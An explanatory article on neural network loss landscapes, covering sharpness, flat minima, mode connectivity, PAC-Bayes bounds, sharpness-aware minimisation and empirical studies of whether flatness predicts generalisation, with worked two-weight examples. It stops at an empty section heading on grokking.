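# The global structure of neural network loss landscapes, and the limits of local sharpness

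## What is a loss landscape, and what makes a property of it local or global?

A neural network's loss landscape is its training loss viewed as a function of all its weights. Each setting of the weights is a point, the loss is the height at that point, and training is a search for somewhere low. Large networks have many low places. Networks at some of them do well on new data and networks at others do badly, and training loss alone cannot distinguish them. The best-known attempt to do so measures how sharply the loss curves around the single point where training stopped. Other work studies the wider landscape, including whether the low places connect, how much room they take up and which of them training reaches.

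### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the products and an adjustable offset, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The neurons are arranged in layers, and one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The adjustable numbers, including the offsets, are called weights.

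*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes training as starting from a list of inputs paired with correct outputs. A loss function measures how far the network's output on one example is from the correct one, and the training loss is the average of this measure over the list. The goal, however, is a low average loss on new examples from the same source. How well a network does on such examples is called its generalisation, which in practice researchers estimate on a test set kept out of training.

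Most training uses some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm draws a batch of B training examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in which the batch's loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way against it:

weights ← weights − η × (average gradient over the batch)

The number η is the learning rate. Different batches give different gradients, so the path is noisy, and two runs from the same starting weights can finish in different places. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) uses "SGD noise" for this run-to-run randomness, which comes from the order of the examples and any random changes made to them. A common approximation, reviewed in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), treats SGD as smooth descent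 plus a random force. The strength of this noise scales with η/B, so a larger learning rate or a smaller batch makes training noisier. The approximation assumes small steps, leaves out momentum (carrying over part of the previous step, as many optimisers do), and fails for very large batches.

Modern networks usually have more weights than training examples. This is overparameterisation, and it is why the training loss settles so little. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained a small network to judge whether two integers have the same parity. It had about 62,000 weights and 304 training entries. They ran it 1,000 times on the same data from different random starting weights, using the whole training set at every step, so that batch noise played no part. Only 177 of the runs finished with a test accuracy of 95% or more, on a task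 where guessing gives 50%. (They were studying grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data, so the proportion is no guide to ordinary networks.)

### A landscape with two weights

A network with two weights is enough to show most of the ideas, and its loss surface can be drawn, unlike that of a network with 62,000 weights. The network f(x) = abx multiplies its input by a and then by b. If it is trained on one example with input 1 and correct output 1, its loss is (ab − 1)². It is overparameterised because it has two weights and one training example. *The Landscape of Multi-Layer Linear Neural Network* (Yang, 2021) plots this surface, and *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) works out the geometry for chains of such multiplications of any length.

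The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. These solutions form a hyperbola with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Gradient descent gets close to the curve quickly. From (2, 1), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (2, 4), one step with learning rate 0.1 leads to (1.8, 0.6), where the loss is 0.0064. The only other point where the gradient is zero is the origin, where the loss is 1. The origin is a saddle point because the loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs.

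The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes the loss's curvature. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For this loss, the diagonal entries are 2b² and 2a², and the off-diagonal entry is 4ab − 2, which equals 2 on the solution curve. The eigenvalues there are 0 and 2(a² + b²). The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss doesn't change. The other measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move off the curve, which is what sharpness means.

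The largest eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1), its lowest value on the branch, and just over 32 at (4, ¼). A step of length 0.1 in the steepest direction raises the loss by about 0.02 from (1, 1) and by about 0.16 from (4, ¼). Multiplying one weight by a factor and dividing the other by the same factor changes the sharpness but not the function, so both points compute f(x) = x.

Sharpness still matters to training here. Mulayoff and Michaeli use the known stability condition that gradient descent cannot settle at a solution whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (4, ¼). In their experiment, gradient descent started near a solution that was too sharp and moved along the valley until it reached a flat enough stretch.

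Batch noise also favors flat solutions. Suppose there are two training examples, both with input 1, whose correct outputs are 1.2 and 0.8. The average loss is (ab − 1)² + 0.04, so the solutions are still the points on the curve ab = 1. On that curve, a batch of both examples gives no gradient, but a batch of one gives 0.4 × (b, a), with a sign that depends on the example, so the weights keep moving. This gradient has length 0.57 at (1, 1) and 1.6 at the sharper point (4, ¼), and it points exactly along the direction in which the loss curves most. Huang and Deng report that the noise in real networks also tends to align with the Hessian, which would make SGD better at leaving sharp places than evenly spread noise of the same strength.

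The largest eigenvalue and the trace are equal in the two-weight network, but they can differ in large networks. Huang and Deng describe the typical Hessian of a trained network as having a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero, so there are many directions in which the loss hardly changes.

### Regions, paths and barriers

A low-loss region is the set of all weight settings whose loss is at or below a chosen threshold. In the two-weight example, the region has two separate pieces for any threshold below 1, a strip around each branch. At a threshold of exactly 1, the region also includes the axes, which connect the two pieces.

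A path is a continuous route through weight space, and each point on it is a network with its own loss. On any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), the weight a goes from 1 to −1, so it must equal 0 at some point. At that point the network outputs zero for every input, and the loss is 1. The loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along a path above the losses at its ends, is therefore at least 1 on every such path, and exactly 1 on the straight line through the origin. In a similar exercise from Petersen and Zech, the network has one neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs, and every path from a rising function to a falling one must pass through a constant function. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) replace a and b with square matrices and still find two pieces.

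Solutions on the same branch are connected, but not necessarily by a straight line. The hyperbola from (4, ¼) to (¼, 4) stays at zero loss, while the straight line between them passes through (2.125, 2.125), where the loss is about 12.4. That is about twelve times as high as the barrier between the two branches, so a high barrier on the straight line is not evidence that two solutions are disconnected. Two solutions are mode connected if some low-loss path joins them, and linearly mode connected if the straight line is such a path.

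Papers measure barriers from different baselines. Frankle and colleagues take the highest error on the straight line and subtract the mean of the errors at its two ends, and *BUMP* (2026) does the same with the loss. Lin and Wang subtract a line drawn between the two endpoint losses, as does *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025). The baselines agree when both ends have the same loss. Otherwise, one can give a positive barrier where the other gives zero. For example, on the straight line from (1, 1), with loss 0, to the half-trained point (1, ½), with loss 0.25, the loss climbs steadily with no hump in between. The barrier is 0.125 above the mean of the ends, but zero above the line between them. The choice hardly matters for two well-trained networks, but it can when one of them stopped early or when the comparison uses test loss.

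Other conventions for measuring barriers vary. Frankle and colleagues measure the share of misclassified examples and treat a rise of under 2% as no barrier. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, first search for a good curved path, then subtract the value at its worst point from the mean of the endpoint values, so a barrier appears as a negative number. Barrier heights from different papers can rarely be compared without checking these details.

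### Local, global and in between

A property of the landscape is local if an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of one solution is enough to compute it. The Hessian, its largest eigenvalue and its trace are local. A property is global if computing it requires distant points or several solutions. Barriers and the number of pieces in a low-loss region are global. Yang and colleagues add another global property, CKA similarity, which scores from 0 to 1 how similar two trained networks' outputs are on the same inputs.

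The distinction matters because the Hessian at a solution does not determine the landscape further away. For example, the network f(x) = (a + b − 1)x, trained on the same example as the product network, has loss (a + b − 2)². At (1, 1) the two landscapes have the same loss, the same gradient and the same Hessian, whose entries are all 2. But the solutions of the new network form one straight line with no barrier between any two of them, while those of the product network form two branches separated by a barrier of 1. Higher derivatives at (1, 1) would distinguish the landscapes, and for losses this simple they would even determine the whole surface, but this approach is impractical for a network with millions of weights.

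Conversely, knowing that two solutions lie on the same branch doesn't determine how sharp either is, because the largest eigenvalue on a branch can take any value from 4 upwards.

Plots of the loss along the line joining two solutions are common, but they are not a safe way to judge sharpness. Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that in a two-weight network, the loss has the same curvature along that line at the flattest solution on a branch and at any other solution on the same branch. For (1, 1) and (4, ¼), this curvature is about 1.06 at both points, although the largest Hessian eigenvalues are 4 and 32. The line crosses the valley at a slant, so the plot misses the direction of greatest curvature.

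Some quantities, such as the volume of a low-loss region, fall between local and global. Within a tiny ball around a solution, the volume is little more than a summary of the curvature, but over the whole region it depends on how far the region extends. In the two-weight example, with a threshold of 0.01 and both weights limited to at most 10 in size, the strip around each branch has an area of about 0.92. Raising the limit to 100 doubles the area, because the strip gets thinner further out but never closes. Huang and Deng discuss a related quantity, local entropy, which counts the low-loss settings within a chosen distance of a solution. It covers a wider area than the Hessian does, but nothing beyond that distance.

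The two-weight network cannot show which of these properties matters for generalisation, because all its solutions compute f(x) = x and so do equally well on new data, whatever their sharpness and whichever branch they are on. The evidence has to come from networks whose solutions compute different functions. Yang and colleagues trained thousands of such networks, and in one comparison two groups had almost the same Hessian eigenvalues but different test accuracy.

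That result bears on the claim that sharpness is *insufficient* to explain generalisation, meaning that networks of equal sharpness can generalise differently, so something else must account for the difference. A single well-controlled comparison can support this claim. It is easily confused with the claim that sharpness is *irrelevant*, meaning that it carries no information about generalisation. The same experiments count against that second claim, because the best test accuracy came from networks in landscapes that were both well connected and locally flat.

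## Why are flat minima thought to generalise better?

The belief that flat (low-sharpness) solutions do better on new data draws on an argument about information, an observation about batch size, a family of theorems, and a training method that improves test accuracy.

### Description length

The oldest argument is about information. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997), which builds on their earlier paper *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays nearly constant. A flat solution takes fewer bits to describe than a sharp one, because its weights can be rounded more coarsely without spoiling the fit. Among models that fit the data equally well, the minimum description length principle prefers the one with the shortest description, because a short description leaves little room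 for accidental features of the training set.

A weight can be encoded by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it, each time writing a 1 or a 0 for the half that holds the weight, until the interval lies within the weight's tolerance. Halving the tolerance takes one more bit. If each of a network's 62,000 weights needs ten times the precision, the description grows by about 206,000 bits.

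Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's algorithm minimised the training error plus an estimate of this bit count. They tried it on a classification task with 200 noisy training points, where no method can get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained with the algorithm ended within 0.25 percentage points of that limit, while ten with the same starting weights but ordinary training ended 1.1 to 1.4 points above it. The networks had only 20 hidden neurons.

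Their definition describes a region that may extend a long way, but their algorithm measured a box around a single solution. Many later papers instead use Hessian eigenvalues, which are an even more local measure.

### Large batches and sharp solutions

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used flatness to explain why networks trained with large batches often did worse on new data. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set, in both cases until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was always above 98%, but test accuracy was lower with large batches on all six networks, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

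"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning" measured sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the highest loss. Each weight w could move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). The large-batch solutions were 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, going from small to large batches raised sharpness from 13 to 422 and lowered test accuracy from 63.1% to 57.8%. However, the drop in accuracy was not proportional to the increase in sharpness. On a network that classified handwritten digits, sharpness rose from 1.2 to 205 while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

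One proposed explanation is that gradient noise pushes the weights out of narrow valleys when batches are small but is too weak to do so when batches are large.

Later work weakened the link to batch size. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traces the gap to the number of weight updates. One pass through 50,000 images takes about 195 updates with batches of 256 and only 10 with batches of 5,000. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), reports that adjusting the number of updates can close the gap completely. It also reports that batches of up to 8,192 images do not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, when training uses a gradual warm-up and a learning rate proportional to the batch size. The second result fits the noise account quite well, since raising η and B in proportion leaves the noise strength unchanged. Both results show that a large batch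 need not harm generalisation, but they don't show whether flatness matters.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes theory gives flatness a place in a proved guarantee. It bounds the expected loss on new data of a network with randomly perturbed weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, state one form as follows. Let w be the trained weights, L̂ the training loss, L the expected loss on new data, and m the number of training examples. Let ν be random noise that adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to every weight, and let E stand for the average over that noise. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set,

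E[L(w + ν)] ≤ L̂(w) + (E[L̂(w + ν)] − L̂(w)) + 4√((‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ)) / m)

The term in brackets after L̂(w) is the expected sharpness, the average rise in training loss when noise is added to the weights. The square root contains a penalty for the distance between the trained weights and a "prior", a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. Here the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, so the penalty grows with the squared length of the weight vector, ‖w‖². Increasing the noise level σ reduces this penalty but raises the expected sharpness. At a flat solution, σ can be large with little rise in loss, so the bound can be low.

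The guarantee applies to the average noisy network, not to the trained network itself, as *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out. In this simple form, it is also usually too loose to guarantee anything. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a loss between 0 and 1, the square-root term stays below 1 only if ‖w‖ is less than about 79σ. A network with a million weights of typical size s has ‖w‖ = 1,000s, so σ would have to be over 12 times the size of a typical weight, and noise that strong would ruin the network's predictions. Neyshabur and colleagues used the bound to decide what to measure. They concluded that sharpness controls only one of the two terms and means little without the weight norm. Among their smaller networks, those trained on random labels, which cannot generalise, were less sharp than those trained on the true labels.

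### Training for flatness

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues turned a related bound into a training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). Their bound replaces the average over noise with the worst case within a radius ρ, so SAM minimises the highest loss within distance ρ of the weights, plus an ordinary penalty on the weight norm.

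Finding the exact worst point at each step would be far too slow, so SAM approximates the loss near w as a straight slope, on which the worst point lies directly uphill. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the batch gradient g at the current weights w, and find the uphill point w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the batch gradient at that uphill point, return to w, and apply it there: w ← w − η × (gradient at the uphill point).

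The full derivative of the objective also has second-order terms. Foret and colleagues dropped them to save time, and including them made the results worse in an initial experiment.

The two-weight network from the previous section shows how SAM favours flat solutions. With very small steps, plain gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, so its starting point determines where on the solution curve it ends. From (2, 0.6), with ρ = 0.1, SAM's uphill point is about (2.03, 0.70). The gradient there is (0.57, 1.67), against (0.24, 0.80) at (2, 0.6), so SAM reduces a by more, relative to its reduction of b, than plain gradient descent does. Repeated updates shrink the difference between the weights and move the network along the valley towards its flattest point, (1, 1).

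SAM computes two gradients per update, so Foret and colleagues let the SGD runs train for twice as long and kept the better SGD score. SAM still cut the test error of one wide convolutional network from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and that of a larger network from 19.7% to 14.6% on CIFAR-100.

These gains are good evidence that SAM is useful, but weaker evidence that flatness explains generalisation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, distinguish quantities that help when training penalises them from quantities that correlate with generalisation across trained networks. For example, penalising the squared weight norm often improves test accuracy, but the norm does not reliably predict which of two networks generalises better.

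### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) criticised the measures of sharpness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Their argument uses the ReLU, a common nonlinear function that passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So if one layer's weights are multiplied by α and the next layer's are divided by α, the network computes the same function and generalises equally well.

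The rescaling does change the curvature, dividing the second derivatives within the first layer by α² and multiplying those within the second layer by α². In the two-weight example, taking α = 10 moves the solution from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The diagonal entries of the Hessian go from 2 and 2 to 0.02 and 200, and the largest eigenvalue rises from 4 to about 200. Dinh and colleagues proved that any ReLU solution with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent solution whose largest eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can become large at once.

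Other definitions of flatness fail too:

- **Worst loss within a fixed radius.** For a radius of 0.1, the highest loss is about 0.02 around (1, 1) and about 1 around (10, 0.1), where the radius is wide enough to reduce the second weight to zero.
- **Volume of the surrounding low-loss region.** For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every solution with non-zero layers, so all solutions are equally flat. The strip around the hyperbola, whose area keeps growing with the allowed weight size, behaves in the same way.

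Like rescaling, a smooth change of coordinates on weight space can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp without changing the set of available functions. Dinh and colleagues concluded that flatness has meaning only relative to a particular parametrisation. They did not dispute the observation that, among the solutions training finds, flatter ones tend to generalise better.

Training is more likely to reach some equivalent solutions than others. Under the stability condition from the previous section, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 cannot settle at (10, 0.1). Sharpness might therefore still be informative about generalisation among the solutions that training reaches, even if it is meaningless across all of weight space.

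Rescaling can also make any solution sharper without limit, but it can't make every solution arbitrarily flat. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) observes that rescaling whole layers leaves the ratios between eigenvalues within a layer unchanged. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) derives lower limits on sharpness for networks without nonlinear functions. In a chain of n weights whose product must be 1, the flattest solution has a largest eigenvalue of 2n. With two weights, this is the 4 at (1, 1).

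### Measures that survive rescaling

The most common fix is adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) define it in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, crediting Kwon and colleagues. In its worst-case form, it is the largest rise in loss over all perturbations δ for which the vector of ratios δᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ. If a rescaling multiplies a weight by ten, the permitted change to that weight also grows tenfold. The perturbed networks then compute the same set of functions as before, so the largest rise in loss is unchanged.

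For a small radius around a minimum, adaptive sharpness is approximately

(ρ²/2) · λmax(∇²L ⊙ |w||w|ᵀ)

Here ∇²L is the Hessian, λmax is the largest eigenvalue, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The product's entry for weights i and j is therefore their second derivative times |wᵢ||wⱼ|. At (1, 1) every Hessian entry is 2 and every multiplier is 1, so the eigenvalues are 0 and 4. At (10, 0.1) the Hessian has 0.02 and 200 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, and the multipliers are 100 and 0.01 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. All four products are again 2, so the largest eigenvalue is again 4.

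*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) defines the relative flatness of a layer as the squared norm of its weights multiplied by the largest eigenvalue, or the trace, of that layer's part of the Hessian. In the two-weight network, this is a² × 2b² = 2 for the first layer at every point on the curve, and the second layer has the same value. Rescaling whole layers doesn't change the measure, but rescaling single neurons can, so the paper defines another version for that case.

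Rényi sharpness differs more from the earlier measures. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, divide each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by the sum of the layer's eigenvalues, giving shares pᵢ that add up to 1. They define sharpness as the negative of the Rényi entropy, log(Σ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α), where α is now a chosen positive number other than 1. This sharpness is low when the curvature is evenly spread and high when a few directions dominate. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same number, so the shares and the sharpness don't change.

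The overall amount of curvature also cancels. With α = 2, a layer with eigenvalues 100 and 100 scores −0.69, while one with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 scores −0.02. The second layer counts as sharper, even though its loss rises far more slowly, because Rényi sharpness measures how uneven the eigenvalues are. Zhang and colleagues think this unevenness is what matters for generalisation, and they report strong correlations and prove two bounds to support that view.

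### What invariance does and does not buy

Two weight settings that compute the same function have the same test accuracy, so a measure that gives them different values must be wrong about at least one of them. An invariant measure avoids this problem because it gives both settings the same value. When Petzka and colleagues randomly rescaled the layers of trained networks by factors between 5 and 25, the correlation between plain Hessian measures and generalisation became very weak, while the correlation for relative flatness, which is invariant to this rescaling, did not change.

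But invariance alone does not make a measure useful for predicting generalisation. For example, a network's output on the first training image is unchanged by every weight symmetry, yet it predicts nothing about test accuracy. A measure can also be useful in practice without being invariant. Cheng and colleagues found that the plain weight norm, which rescaling can change arbitrarily, can still help to explain generalisation among networks trained by SGD with a penalty on large weights.

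A flatness measure that is invariant to one symmetry may not be invariant to others. Many classifiers use the softmax function to convert class scores to probabilities, which don't change if the same amount is added to every score. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, studied a convenient upper bound that researchers use instead of exact relative flatness for the last layer. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the probabilities and the exact measure unchanged, but can make the upper bound arbitrarily large.

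A remaining weakness of adaptive sharpness is its sensitivity to the scale of the output layer. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its last layer by a number above 1 changes no predicted class, but it makes the network more confident and pushes the usual training loss, cross-entropy, towards zero. Suppose a two-class classifier has one weight, which can move by up to 10%, and is trained on one example with input 1. The loss rises by at most about 0.0043 when the weight is 5 and about 0.00008 when it is 10. By this measure the second network is over 50 times flatter, even though both make the same decisions. Andriushchenko and colleagues adopt a fix that divides the class scores for each input by their standard deviation before computing the loss. The scale then has no effect, but the sharpness is measured on a slightly different loss from the one that training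 minimised.

Whether a repaired measure predicts generalisation is an empirical question, which Andriushchenko and colleagues split into two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates closely with generalisation across trained networks. The weak one is that the flattest networks generalise well, though some sharp networks may too. Even the weak hypothesis does not always hold. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) describes settings with two-layer ReLU networks in which some of the flattest solutions generalise poorly. Sharpness-minimising algorithms also fail in some of these settings, but in others they still find solutions that generalise, so their success there must depend on something besides flatness.

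## How well does sharpness predict generalisation in practice?

Flatness may correlate with better generalisation, may cause it, and may even be sufficient to explain the differences in generalisation between networks. A single well-controlled comparison can refute sufficiency, but testing for correlation requires a large pool of trained networks, and testing for causation requires an experiment that changes sharpness while holding other factors fixed.

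### Correlation in small convolutional networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, reported the most favourable evidence that sharpness correlates with generalisation. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations of three values for each of seven choices: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) and dropout (switching off random neurons during training). Repeats and a second dataset, photographs of house numbers, brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network once its loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise differences in training loss would have predicted some of the differences in generalisation.

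"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" scored over 40 measures with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the measure puts them in the same order as their generalisation gaps (test error minus training error) and −1 if it reverses them, and τ is the average over all pairs. The best sharpness measure scored 0.484, so it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. It depends on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before the training error passes 10%. The plain weight norm scored 0.073. A theoretical bound built from each layer's largest singular value scored −0.537, so it put most pairs in the wrong order.

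A high τ can be misleading, because a measure that captured the effect of depth perfectly but was random on everything else would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one of the seven choices, and averaged the results. On this score, the depth-only measure fell to 0.11, while sharpness reached 0.516. Ranking networks by the true gap plus random noise of 0.02 gave 0.487. Sharpness did best when depth (0.82), learning rate (0.76) or weight decay (0.74) varied, and worst when width (0.27) or dropout (0.15) did.

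In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to averaging rank correlations across settings. An average of 0.5 could come from a measure that orders three quarters of the pairs correctly in every setting, or from one that orders every pair correctly in three quarters of the settings and every pair wrongly in the rest. They argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by the setting where it does worst.

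Their own tests covered 24 measures and about 1.6 million comparisons on the same two datasets. In each test, they changed one setting, such as depth, trained ten networks at each of its two values, and counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation. Every measure, including those based on sharpness, was wrong every time in at least one test. One flatness measure derived from PAC-Bayes theory did well when depth went from three layers to four but failed completely when it went from four to five.

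Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was smaller than the random variation between runs, which left only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons. Jiang and colleagues did not do this, so their scores for width may be partly noise.

A measure fails the worst-case test if it does badly in even one setting. Failures on this test therefore show that lower sharpness does not always go with better generalisation, but it may still usually do so. Flatness measures from PAC-Bayes theory did well on average in the stricter study.

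### Transformers and fine-tuned networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness also correlates with generalisation in transformers. They used worst-case adaptive sharpness, so rescaling could not distort the results. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training data, which is an easier test than the one Jiang and colleagues used.

They started with 56 vision transformers (ViT-B/16) trained from scratch on ImageNet by other researchers, with different amounts of dropout, weight decay and data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. When sharpness was measured with normalised class scores, the networks fell into two clusters, those trained with dropout or a related technique and those trained without, but the clusters did not match the test errors. Without the normalisation, sharpness correlated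 negatively with test error, and the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

CLIP is a model pretrained on images and their captions. Among the original CLIP and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen training settings, sharpness did not predict which network did best on ImageNet. On altered test sets, such as sketches of the same objects, the flatter networks did consistently worse.

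The last pool was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed. They did almost equally well on ordinary test questions, but on questions designed to catch networks that rely on shortcuts, their error rates in one category ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04. This is a particularly clean test because sharpness could not correlate with error merely by reflecting differences in training settings.

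Sharpness may have predicted generalisation poorly because many of these networks had not reached a training error near zero, where the measure reflects curvature rather than slope. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 residual networks (ResNet-18, a common convolutional design) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with a training error of 1% or less. Among residual networks with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, it reached −0.68 when the class scores were not normalised. The results did not support the strong hypothesis (a close correlation) or the weak one (that the flattest networks generalise well) in any setting, large or small.

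Adaptive sharpness may mostly reflect the learning rate. Higher learning rates gave flatter networks in both CIFAR-10 pools. When a residual network trains from scratch, a higher learning rate also tends to improve generalisation, so flatness looks useful. When fine-tuning a pretrained model such as CLIP, a high learning rate damages features learned from a much larger dataset, so flatness looks harmful. Batch size, momentum and weight decay also affect the noise in SGD, so studies that vary these settings may be measuring the same trend several times.

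### Sharper networks that do better

Techniques meant to prevent overfitting can make networks sharper while improving their performance. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, using matched random seeds. They measured sharpness by the average rise in loss under small perturbations, and by relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which do not change when whole layers are rescaled. The regularised networks were often sharper, yet they did better on new data, were more robust to corrupted images and had more accurate confidence levels. This was often true even of networks trained with SAM, which is designed to reduce sharpness.

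In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) confirmed on CIFAR-100 that larger batches gave larger Hessian eigenvalues. But their regularised networks generalised better than the unregularised ones, despite tending to have larger eigenvalues.

In experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, flatter networks tended to have smaller generalisation gaps when trained without regularisation, but not when trained with both augmentation and SAM. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two unregularised networks have sharpness 1 and 2 and test accuracy 90% and 88%, while two regularised ones have sharpness 5 and 6 and accuracy 95% and 93%. Within each pair, the flatter network is more accurate. Across all four, the sharper network is more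 accurate in four of the six comparisons, so τ for "flatter is better" falls from 1 within each pair to −1/3 overall. The residual networks on CIFAR-10 followed much the same pattern.

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness depends on the function a network has learned. In an artificial two-class task, they narrowed the gap between the classes, which required the networks to learn a more exact boundary. The solutions became sharper even when the networks classified every new example correctly.

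Regularised solutions may measure as sharper partly because they are less confident, with smaller class scores. Once a network fits its training data, greater confidence lowers these measures, as it does adaptive sharpness, and regularisation often limits confidence. Even if so, the measures would still be poor predictors of generalisation.

Sharpness correlates with generalisation mainly among similar networks trained in similar ways, and most reliably among small convolutional networks trained from scratch. When training recipes differ, the correlation can vanish or change sign. A network's sharpness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the network was trained.

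### Changing sharpness on purpose

In *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) changed training settings known to lower the largest Hessian eigenvalue and checked whether test accuracy rose. They trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy, with batches of either 100 or 5,000 images.

Raising the learning rate lowered the largest eigenvalue at both batch sizes. Test accuracy rose with the small batches but levelled off with the large ones. With large batches, the eigenvalue stayed close to 2/η, the stability limit for gradient descent at learning rate η, so the learning rate more or less determined it. Some small-batch and large-batch networks ended with similar eigenvalues, but the small-batch ones had much better test accuracy.

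Kaur and colleagues then raised the learning rate η and the batch size B together, keeping fixed the ratio η/B, which sets the strength of the gradient noise. Test accuracy hardly changed, in line with the constant noise, while the largest eigenvalue fell as the learning rate rose. This fits the idea that accuracy and the eigenvalue are correlated only when an experiment changes both at once.

Their results with SAM are the most direct evidence on whether a lower eigenvalue causes better generalisation. A larger SAM radius lowered the eigenvalue at both batch sizes, but it improved test accuracy only with batches of 100. With batches of 5,000, accuracy stayed the same or fell. If a lower eigenvalue caused better generalisation, accuracy should have improved in both cases. Similarly, too much dropout lowered the eigenvalue and harmed accuracy, while batch normalisation, which standardises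 the signals inside a network during training, improved accuracy without consistently lowering the eigenvalue.

Kaur and colleagues studied mainly one architecture, and rescaling a network's weights can change their sharpness measure arbitrarily. But all of their networks came from ordinary training, so artificial rescaling cannot explain the mismatch between sharpness and generalisation.

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026), Bennett revives the rescaling objection and draws the stronger conclusion that the geometry of weight space cannot cause anything. That holds for the raw curvature of a finished network. But during training, the stability limit keeps gradient descent from settling at very sharp solutions, so curvature can influence which function training reaches.

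Another way to defend flatness against the objection is to use a measure that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) builds such a measure from the Fisher information, which describes how quickly a network's predicted probabilities change with its weights, and uses a PAC-Bayes bound to link the measure to generalisation.

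### Grokking

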